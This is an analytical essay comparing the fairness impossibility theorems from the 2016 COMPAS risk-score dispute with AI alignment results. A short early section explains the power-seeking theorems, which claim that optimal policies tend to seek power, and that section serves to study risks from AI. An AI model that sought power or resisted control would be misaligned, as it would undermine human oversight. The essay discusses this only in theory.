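# Fairness Impossibility Theorems as a Precedent for Reading AI Alignment Theorems

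## What the two kinds of theorem claim and the terms they use

Fairness impossibility theorems concern tools that predict something about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a borrower will repay a loan. Researchers proved the best-known ones in 2016, during a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in many American courts. The theorems show that when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, several measures of equal treatment cannot all hold at once unless the predictions are perfect. People soon began describing the result as a proof that fairness is impossible, and researchers have since argued about how much of that claim the mathematics supports.

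AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want, and an alignment theorem is a formal result that someone presents as relevant to whether AI systems will do so. The best known are the power-seeking theorems (2019–2022), which prove that under certain conditions most goals favour keeping power. Others are impossibility theorems, for instance about verifying or controlling an AI system. People have now used and criticised the fairness theorems for ten years. Can we learn anything from that history about how to read the alignment theorems?

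At least one survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), lists "impossibility theorems in AI alignment" and the "fairness impossibility theorem" in consecutive rows of a table. It gives them identical codes, which mark both as proven results about trade-offs in formal models rather than in systems that learn from data. This shared form is a reason to compare them, but it does not settle whether the same cautions apply to both. To judge that, a reader needs to know the terms in which each theorem is stated.

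### Counting errors in a group of 100

Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a score of either 0.6 or 0.2, and a court flags everyone with 0.6 as high risk. The outcome is a new arrest within two years. A "positive" is a person for whom the outcome occurs, with no suggestion that this is good. These are invented counts:

| | Flagged (score 0.6) | Not flagged (score 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
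| Outcome occurs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Outcome does not occur | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Four numbers come straight out of the table.

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the group for whom the outcome in fact occurs: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really are positive: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of really negative people whom the court flags: 20 of 60, or 33%.
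- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of really positive people whom the court does not flag: 10 of 40, or 25%.

The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry mistakenly defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which in this table would be 20 of 50, or 40%. That is 1 minus the PPV, so under this definition equal PPVs would guarantee equal false positive rates, and much of the conflict that the 2016 proofs uncovered would seem to disappear.

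Calibration concerns the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require calibration within groups, which means that in every group, a fraction *p* of the people given a score of *p* have the outcome. The table's one group meets this condition, since 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, and so do 20% of those with a score of 0.2. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a slightly weaker version, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group, so a score on a scale of 1 to 10 can qualify without being a probability. Under either version, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, calibration does not depend on any later decision. An FPR does, because it exists only once somebody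 has picked a cutoff.

Two more terms compare groups at such a cutoff. Predictive parity means equal PPV in every group, and error-rate balance means equal FPR and equal FNR. With only two possible scores, calibration guarantees predictive parity, but Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can violate it. If the tool also gave some people a score of 0.9, and the court flagged them along with the people who scored 0.6, a group with many 0.9s would have a higher PPV than a group with few, even if every score were accurate.

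Suppose the court scores a second group of 100, in which only 16 people have the outcome, with the same error rates as before. It misses a quarter of the 16 and flags the other 12. It also flags a third of the 84 negatives, which is 28 people. Of the 40 people flagged, 12 have the outcome, so the PPV is 30%, compared with 60% in the first group. A score of 0.6 now corresponds to a risk of 0.3, so calibration has failed. The gap in PPV comes from the difference in base rates, and the 2016 proofs show that no scoring method can remove it while keeping the error rates equal, unless prediction is perfect.

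None of these numbers is fairness itself. Chouldechova, who proved one of the two results, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one."

### Rewards, and two kinds of policy

The power-seeking theorems instead use terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial, error and numerical feedback. A reward function assigns a number to each state of an environment. For a robot vacuum cleaner in a three-room flat, a state consists of the robot's position and which rooms are dirty, and a designer might award one point for each clean room.

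A policy specifies what the robot does in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible reward, which here means getting the rooms clean as soon as possible and keeping them clean. The trained policy is what the robot does after training, and it may be good without being optimal. The robot might never clean under the sofa because it seldom went there during training. It might also have learned to head for the kitchen table, where the crumbs usually are, without keeping track of reward internally.

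Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used optimal policies as their formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents". Their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and they write that in complicated environments even learned policies of superhuman skill are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but the paper does not prove this, which matters when someone cites the theorem about a trained system.

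### "None can" and "most do"

An impossibility theorem states that no system can meet all of a given set of conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved one for calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require people with the same outcome to receive the same average score in both groups. Scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This holds however the scores are produced, so the theorem applies to a judge working from experience as much as to software. A single counterexample that satisfies the assumptions would refute it.

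A tendency theorem is a claim that most cases of a certain kind behave in a certain way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a toy case. A decision-maker receives a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A on a 1 and B on any other number. It therefore "tends to" choose B, because five of the six settings lead to B. This tendency describes the range of settings and does not predict the choice on any one occasion. If an owner always enters 1, the decision-maker will choose A every time, and the statement about most settings will still be true. The paper contrasts this with a stubborn decision-maker that chooses A whatever the number. No setting can redirect it, so the theorem does not apply to it.

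In the power-seeking theorems, the reward function plays the role of the number. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the resulting functions favour each option. They say that "most" favour an action when at least as many favour it as favour the alternative. This counts every rearrangement equally. They concede in a footnote that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Concluding that the result probably holds for the next system a company builds requires a further premise about which reward functions people actually write.

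People misuse the two kinds of theorem in different ways. A reader can overextend an impossibility theorem by forgetting one of its conditions. A reader who remembers every condition of a tendency theorem can still misread it by treating a count of possibilities as a probability. A well-behaved AI system is not a counterexample to the power-seeking theorems, just as the owner who enters 1 is not a counterexample to the toy case.

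### Where a reader can disagree

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions hold, so people can misread a correct proof. They can dispute the proof itself, whether its assumptions match the world, or the practical conclusion someone draws from the theorem.

A dispute about a theorem's proof concerns whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If a step is wrong and nobody can repair it, the theorem is left unproved. Most of the argument over fairness has not been about the proofs.

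Whether a theorem matches the world depends on both its stated assumptions and the formal terms chosen to stand for ordinary ones. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, reconstructs a well-documented case from physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine with the symmetries relating types of particle only in a trivial way. Work on the question mostly stopped. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims produced a nontrivial combination, now known as supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it among their conditions, that one particular kind of algebra represents the symmetries. The three groups used a more general kind, which left the original derivation intact. On fairness, Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, similarly questions what a formal term represents. He grants that calibration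 and equal false positive rates usually conflict, but asks whether equal false positive rates measure fairness at all. If they do not, the proof still holds, but the conflict matters less for fairness.

The practical conclusion is what someone proposes to do or believe because of the theorem. Dardashti treats a no-go theorem, the physicists' name for an impossibility result, as a contradiction among several elements, and observes that the theorem by itself does not settle which element to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues took the same view of their own result and did not recommend a way to handle the conflict, but others have made many recommendations. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, surveys proposals to relax the criteria, rank one above another, or stop basing the decision on a prediction, all of which are compatible with the proof. Green and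 Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, also accept the mathematics, but object to calling an incompatibility among three statistical measures the "impossibility of fairness." They worry more that people will hear the phrase as permission to give up on the ethical question.

Popularizing a theorem means restating it after publication for people who will not read the proof, and these restatements tend to omit conditions. For example, course notes from the University of Toronto list five fairness criteria and tell students that they generally "cannot satisfy more than one of these at once" unless base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues ruled out only the combination of three conditions, which leaves some pairs possible.

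Contesting a theorem means disputing it in any of the three places, as Long does with the choice of measure. Re-scoping means restating what it shows under narrower or different conditions, without finding an error in the proof. Turner does this on a small scale in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he predicts power-seeking from learned policies "insofar as" they optimize the reward function they were trained on. A reader who doubts that trained systems optimize that function can accept the prediction and still expect no power-seeking from them. But narrowing a theorem does not refute it, and the broader claim may be true for reasons the theorem does not cover.

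How much the fairness case can help a reader of alignment theorems depends on how similar the disputed assumptions are in the two cases. Court records show how often each group is rearrested, although people can still dispute whether arrests are a fair record of crime. The corresponding facts for the power-seeking theorems are which reward functions developers will choose and how closely trained policies will approach optimal ones, and no comparable records exist for these.

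## 2016: the COMPAS dispute and the two proofs

The dispute began on 23 May 2016, when the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article about risk scores in the courts. It examined COMPAS, a tool sold by a company called Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of committing further crimes. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, but Northpointe examined the same records and concluded that it was not. By October, two mathematical papers had shown how both sides' figures could be correct.

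### ProPublica's count

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters counted medium and high together as higher risk, because Northpointe writes in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

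They had two full years of records for 7,214 people. These are their counts for Black and white defendants, with the resulting rates. "Flagged" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
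| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's case rested on the last two rows. COMPAS had flagged Black defendants with no new arrest almost twice as often as white defendants with no new arrest, and it had failed to flag white defendants far more often among those who were arrested again. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

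*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the data. ProPublica had not applied a proper cutoff by screening date, which left too large a share of recidivists in the sample. Correcting this lowers the two-year recidivism rate for the whole sample from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it does lower the PPV, which would fall from 61% to about 52% if the error rates for the whole sample stayed exactly as ProPublica reported them. So the disparity that made the news remains after the correction, but a flag was a weaker sign of a later arrest than the published table suggests.

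### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe replied in July with a 37-page critique by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that a score is fair if it predicts equally well for both groups, and that COMPAS did. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants were arrested again, so a flag was slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant. According to ProPublica, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores.

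A practical argument for Northpointe's measure is that a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, and so cannot tell whether the false positive or false negative rate applies. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018) call the share of wrong predictions among people with the same prediction "conditional use error", because practitioners start from the prediction. They use "conditional procedure error" for false positive and false negative rates, which are calculated among people with the same outcome.

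A second defence came in September from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* applied a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is unbiased if its scores predict the outcome in the same way for each group. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of those who were white and 35% of those who were Black were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores.

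They also objected to ProPublica's method. They wrote that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation and similar supervision, but ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. They added that ProPublica had reduced the tool's three categories to two. Neither objection removes the disparity. Broward County used the scores on people awaiting trial, so it was reasonable to test them on that group. Chouldechova also found unequal false positive and false negative rates wherever the cutoff between the two categories was set.

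ProPublica answered that the score looks different to the defendant. Among Black defendants, COMPAS had flagged 59%, but only 51% had a new arrest. Among white defendants, it had flagged 35%, but 39% had a new arrest. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a score might be unbiased from a sentencing judge's point of view but biased from a defendant's.

The same reply wrongly describes the 45% and 23% as shares of "higher risk" defendants whom COMPAS misclassified. They are the shares of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS flagged. Among flagged defendants, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854) had no new arrest, so the disparity reverses with the denominator that ProPublica named.

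So both sides were working from the same four counts per group. Raghavan writes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that they disagreed little about the data but differed on the right way to measure bias.

### Chouldechova's identity

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed how the two sides' figures constrain each other. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*.

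1. The group has *pN* positives, and the tool flags all but the ones it misses. That makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the number of negatives, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

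The *N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the base rate written as odds, positives per negative. With the Broward figures, the equation reads:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Suppose Northpointe had given both groups the same PPV and the same false negative rate. The second and third factors would match, but the first would still differ, so the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants (1.059/0.649). Redesigning the questionnaire could not change this, because the identity is arithmetic on four counts and holds however the flags are produced.

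The identity does not determine the size of the gap, though. The ratio of the false positive rates was 1.91. Base rates contribute a factor of 1.63, and the lower false negative rate for Black defendants contributes a factor of 1.38. Their slightly higher PPV reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates "a direct consequence" of using a score with predictive parity on groups with different base rates. She is right that this produces a gap in the error rates, but how it divides between false positives and false negatives depends on the scores and the choice of cutoff.

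Chouldechova describes three ways to choose which measure differs between the groups. The first keeps the PPVs equal and equalizes the false positive rates. At the white defendants' PPV of 59.1%, this would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%, so the tool would fail to flag most of the Black defendants who reoffend. The second keeps the PPVs equal and equalizes the false negative rates. If both rates were set at the white defendants' levels, the identity gives a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The third gives up predictive parity. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would be 70%, against 59% for white defendants, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for each group. She thinks the third may be the best "at least in some cases", and notes that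 a court could pursue it by setting a different cutoff for each group.

A tool needs only to avoid false positives to be an exception to Chouldechova's result, although people usually describe the exception as perfect prediction. If the PPV is 1 in both groups, the second factor is zero, so both false positive rates are zero whatever the base rates, and the false negative rates can be equal. For example, a tool that flagged only cases that were certain to be positive, and missed 20% of the positives in each group, would satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate balance while still making mistakes. Chouldechova's first version excludes this case by requiring a PPV strictly between 0 and 1. Risk scores for crime are far from meeting the condition for the exception, so it matters little to the COMPAS case.

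Northpointe had accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied partly with likelihood ratios, which measure how much more often a tool flags people who reoffend than people who don't. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica presented this as a sign, independent of base rates, that the test performed differently by race. But rearranging the identity shows that the odds of a flag being correct equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If two groups have the same PPV, the group with the higher base rate must therefore have the lower likelihood ratio. ProPublica also inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, although its own table gives rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

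In October 2016, Chouldechova wrote that equal PPVs at a cutoff follow from calibration, and called this "easily verified". She withdrew the claim in her February 2017 revision, because two groups can have different mixes of scores above the cutoff, and treated predictive parity as a separate condition. The identity is the same in both versions, but the revision changes which property of a score produces the conflict. A reader who knows only the first version will think that calibration alone is enough to produce it.

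Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect penalties under a rule that gives every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of 12 months, Black defendants in Broward with no new arrest would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. Black defendants with a new arrest would also serve more than their white counterparts, by a little under two and a half months, because COMPAS flagged a larger share of them.

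Longer criminal records explain some of the difference. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

The other proof, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, concerns the scores themselves and needs no cutoff. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, balance for the negative class (negatives have the same average score in both groups) and balance for the positive class (positives have the same average score in both groups).

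Each condition addresses a reasonable complaint. In his lecture slides *On Algorithms and Fairness*, Kleinberg defends calibration with the example of hospitals that hire doctors by a score. If women with a given score are more likely to be good doctors than men with the same score, a patient has a reason to choose a doctor by gender. The balance conditions address ProPublica's complaint. If negatives in one group receive higher scores than negatives in the other, they face a disadvantage that, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, they have done nothing to warrant.

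The proof needs one equation per group. Let *k* be the group's base rate, *x* the average score of its negatives and *y* the average score of its positives.

Calibration fixes the group's overall average. If 50 people have a score of 0.6, their scores add up to 30, and calibration requires that 30 of them be positives. The same holds at every other score. Across the whole group, then, the scores add up to the number of positives, and the average score is *k*. But the average is also a mixture of *x* and *y*, weighted by the shares of negatives and positives:

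(1 − *k*)*x* + *ky* = *k*

which rearranges to

*x* = *k*/(1 − *k*) × (1 − *y*)

With the Broward base rates, the equations are *x* = 1.059(1 − *y*) for Black defendants and *x* = 0.649(1 − *y*) for white defendants, where the coefficients are again the base-rate odds. If positives average *y* = 0.6 in both groups, as balance for the positive class requires, negatives must average *x* = 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants, which violates balance for the negative class. Any other shared value of *y* below 1 also gives the two groups different averages for negatives. The two lines meet only at *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Since scores run from 0 to 1, these averages require perfect prediction, with every positive scoring exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0.

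If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. A tool can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score is useless. A more informative score that meets all three may not exist, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that determining whether one does is computationally hard (NP-complete) if everyone with the same recorded features must receive the same score.

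Their closing example is about medicine rather than crime. Suppose more women than men carry some disease, and a test estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. Then at least one of three things must be true: the estimates are skewed for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex receive higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex receive higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

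### When the conditions hold only approximately

Nobody expects two groups to match to the last decimal place, so a natural hope is that a small tolerance makes the problem go away. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a second theorem to address this. Suppose that the three conditions hold to within a relative error of *ε*, so that 0.01 allows a discrepancy of 1%. Then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*), or the positives in each group have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(*ε*), where

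*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4)

As *ε* shrinks to zero, so does *f*(*ε*), and the approximate theorem reduces to the exact one. At a tolerance of 1%, *f* is 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by more than this (0.12), so a score meeting the conditions would need to give positives an average of about 0.9 or higher. COMPAS fell far short of that. Raghavan cites Northpointe's own analysis, in which only about 70% of the time did a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended score higher than a randomly chosen one who did not.

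At a tolerance of 5%, however, *f* is about 0.32. Base rates 12 points apart then count as approximately equal, so the theorem places no limit on the score. A score that meets all three conditions within 5% may still not exist for Broward County, because the bound may be looser than necessary. But the theorem does not show that the conditions are impossible to meet at every tolerance, and researchers have since examined what looser standards allow.

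### A cutoff or a whole scale

The two theorems are often cited as one result, and both use the base-rate odds, but one concerns average scores and the other error rates. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal false positive rates, or the reverse. Suppose every negative in one group scores 0.3, while half the negatives in another group score 0.1 and half score 0.5. Both groups' negatives average 0.3, so the negative class is balanced. If a court flags everyone above 0.4, the false positive rate is zero in the first group and 50% in the second.

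The two theorems' assumptions differ even for a tool that gives only two scores. Kleinberg and colleagues cover this case by treating the share of positives among flagged people as one score and the share among unflagged people as the other. Calibration then requires both shares to match across groups. Chouldechova requires only the flagged shares to match, so at a cutoff her theorem derives a conflict from a weaker assumption. The theorems therefore have different exceptions. The tool that flags only people certain to be positive, and misses 20% of positives in each group, is an exception to her theorem but not to the other, because positives make up a larger share of the unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate.

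Giving up one condition can make the rest achievable. Kleinberg's slides mention 2016 work by Hardt, Price and Srebro that equalizes false positive and false negative rates without requiring calibration. A 2017 paper by Pleiss and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Raghavan, finds that calibration can be combined with one balance requirement but, in general, not with two. Others have extended the impossibility. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Stewart and colleagues with showing that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration when base rates differ.

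### Judges, software and any other predictor

Neither proof mentions machine learning. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, each person has a set of recorded features, and a rule turns those features into scores. The rule can be a formula, a neural network, a committee or a coin toss weighted by the features. The proof makes no assumption about how the data were produced, and it allows features that completely reveal a person's group, so letting the tool see race does not avoid the impossibility.

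They even assume that whoever assigns the scores knows exactly what fraction of people with each set of features are positives. Real tools have to estimate this from past cases. The assumption makes the theorem stronger because it rules out bad estimates as the cause of the conflict. More data or a larger model could make the estimates more accurate, but the conflict would remain unless people with identical features always behaved the same way.

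Chouldechova's identity also applies to a judge who has never seen a risk score but detains some defendants because they seem likely to reoffend, since the judge has still divided defendants into flagged and unflagged. The judge's error rates are harder to check in practice, because nobody observes what the detained defendants would have done if released. Raghavan concludes that the difficulty lies in predicting risk at all, whoever does it. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer human judgement to software, or the reverse.

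The 2016 theorem does depend on one assumption about the data, that the outcome is yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) considers predictions of quantities, for which natural versions of calibration and balance also exist. It constructs an example in which imperfect predictions satisfy both, even though the groups have different average outcomes. It also gives a condition under which the impossibility still holds. Someone who predicts how much a borrower will repay, rather than whether the borrower will default, therefore cannot assume that the 2016 theorem applies.

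### What the authors concluded

Kleinberg and colleagues sided with neither ProPublica nor Northpointe. They called it "clearly crucial" for a risk tool to be calibrated, but added that it may still matter if a calibrated tool is unbalanced. They found it striking that, outside the exceptional cases, somebody can always make a reasonable charge of bias against a set of risk scores. Even a carefully built, calibrated score will show some imbalance when base rates differ, so the unequal error rates reported in *Machine Bias* do not by themselves show that the designers were careless or prejudiced, though the imbalance may still be harmful.

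Two years later, Berk and colleagues similarly concluded that "you can't have it all". In one of their invented examples, a parole tool has the same error rates for men and women, but men fail on parole more often, so the tool's predictions of success are wrong 57% of the time for men and 40% for women. Adjusting the tool for men lowers the men's figure to 40%, but it also cuts their false negative rate to half the women's, so the error rates are no longer equal.

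Chouldechova was more willing to take a position. She opposed abandoning statistical tools "on the basis of negative headlines", since a large literature finds that they tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and human decisions may be biased too. But she did not side with Northpointe. She meant her calculations about penalties to show that a score can meet the testing profession's standard and still do more harm to one group, and she wrote in the first version of her paper that balancing error rates is sometimes desirable even if it introduces predictive bias. On this view, which standard to meet depends on what a court does with the score. Her argument about penalties does not apply where a high score leads to help instead of punishment, as in some programmes to reduce risk.

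She also warned that the base rates might be wrong. The Broward records cover arrests, but the courts want to know about crimes, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the table's "no new arrest" rows include unequal proportions of people who did reoffend. The identity would still hold for recorded arrests, but the PPVs and error rates each side quoted could be misleading about crime.

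## 2016 onward: how the result spread through research, the press and the courts

Kleinberg and colleagues posted their proof in September 2016, and newspaper readers had an explanation of it within weeks. Researchers soon cited it as a reason to pursue one measure of fairness at a time, and lawyers cited it as a reason for courts not to score defendants at all. These accounts varied in how much of the theorem they included. An accurate summary includes which criteria conflict and the condition that base rates differ. It should also mention the exception for perfect prediction, though omitting this does little harm when the subject is crime, which no one can predict perfectly.

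### What newspaper readers learned

On 17 October 2016, the *Washington Post* published *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, by four researchers at Stanford and Berkeley (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016). They reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward County cases and found that white and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at nearly the same rate. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. But among all defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

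They explained without algebra why scores that mean the same thing for two groups produce unequal errors. Suppose a tool labels people high-risk or low-risk, and the share who reoffend in each category is the same for both groups. The group that reoffends more often overall must then have a larger share of its members in the high-risk category, including a larger share of those who will not reoffend.

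Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated high-risk reoffend and 20% of those rated low-risk do. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, 75 must have been rated high-risk, and 30 of those do not reoffend. If 40 people in the second group reoffend, 50 must have been rated high-risk, and 20 of those do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 60% in the first group (30 of the 50 people who do not reoffend) and 33% in the second (20 of 60).

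Unlike Chouldechova's identity, this argument also shows which group has the higher false positive rate, because it assumes that each risk category has the same reoffending rate in both groups. If only the high-risk category does, a tool can equalize the false positive rates by missing a larger share of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate.

The article is a fair summary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues stated both premises, credited Kleinberg and colleagues, and pointed out that the limit also applies to human decision-makers. They favoured Northpointe's measure, finding it "hard to call a rule equitable" if the same score means different risks for different groups. But they did not clear COMPAS, because nobody could fully assess its formula, which Northpointe kept secret, and because police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offences. They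 also thought the unequal errors obliged courts to consider other policies, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail.

In late 2016, ProPublica made a broader claim in the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The headline omits the condition that base rates differ, and it uses "bias" to mean the unequal error rates that ProPublica had reported in May. The proofs do not make bias inevitable under Northpointe's definition. The article does mention "unequal base rates" further down, in a quotation from Kleinberg, but it also quotes the *Post* article as saying, without that condition, that it was "actually impossible for a risk score to satisfy both fairness criteria".

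ProPublica's reporters called the new papers "the most far-reaching critique to date" of the fairness of tools like COMPAS. They also reported that a modest change to COMPAS, which Chouldechova had tried on the Broward data, could make it wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. A reader could conclude from the article both that bias is inevitable and that it is easy to remove. But unequal error rates are unavoidable only while a tool keeps predictive parity, which Chouldechova's change gave up. Broward officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

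The magazine *Pacific Standard* ran the same article by Angwin and Larson under the headline "Racial Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable". This headline lacks the words "Researchers Say", although the line beneath it described the disparity as one that "can be addressed".

Popular accounts could be both short and accurate. *What is "Fair"?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the conflict to "different base rates of rearrest among the racial subgroups", then explains what Northpointe's measure offers a judge and why ProPublica's measure is unequal across those groups.

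### Choosing one goal

Researchers wanted to know how much fairness a tool could still achieve. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues required calibration and worked out how much balance a tool could also have.

They required the groups to match on a single measure of error, which could be either kind of error or a weighted sum of the two, instead of on both balance conditions. If developers have already made the scores as accurate as they can, they can match the groups only by making the scores worse for the group with the lower error. The paper's method chooses some members of that group at random and replaces each one's score with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of a group contains positives at the group's base rate.

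For example, suppose a tool gives calibrated scores to two groups with base rates of 50% and 40%. Positives average 0.7 in both groups, while negatives average 0.3 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. To raise the second group's negatives to 0.3, the tool must replace half of that group's scores, chosen at random, with 0.4, its base rate. This also lowers the second group's positives to 0.55, which creates a new gap between the groups' positives without benefiting anyone in the first group.

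Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method makes fewer errors than theirs if the scores must stay calibrated and cannot be made more accurate. They also proved that if the groups must match on two different measures of error, the impossibility returns and only perfect predictors qualify.

They tested the method on three datasets. When predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, they could equalize one kind of error between men and women, but the gap in the other kind grew. When predicting heart conditions among middle-aged and older adults, they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' costs were already almost equal, so the method changed little.

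With COMPAS, they could not equalize the false positives at all. The averages from the Broward example show how this can happen. If Black defendants who were arrested again had an average score of 0.6, those who were not would have averaged 0.42. Replacing every white defendant's score with the white base rate would discard all the tool's information about individual white defendants, yet those who were not arrested again would still average only 0.39.

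The paper overstates this result when it calls calibration "completely incompatible with any error-rate constraints" in the COMPAS case. COMPAS made more false positives about Black defendants and more false negatives about white defendants, so with suitable weights the two kinds of error add up to the same cost for both groups without any change to the scores. Those weights may not match anyone's view of how much harm each error does, but they meet the paper's own definition of a single cost.

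Pleiss and colleagues concluded that in practice "it may be advisable to choose only one of these goals". This is reasonable if the alternative is to withhold information from randomly chosen patients or defendants. It is weaker as general advice, since one of their three experiments found a compromise with almost no downside.

Others drew the same kind of conclusion from the theorem. In an appendix to *Beyond Impossibility* (2022), Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues discussed how three fairness papers had cited it. They found that Pleiss and colleagues' advice showed the strongest resistance to combining the criteria. Kusner and colleagues had recommended counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, partly as a way around the theorem. Padh and colleagues had cited an impossibility result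 to explain why their method did poorly on one measure.

Padh and colleagues described a different conflict, between equal error rates and demographic parity, which means flagging the same share of every group. Demographic parity is not among the 2016 conditions, and the exceptions also differ. When base rates differ, a tool can satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates only by flagging positives and negatives equally often, which makes it useless.

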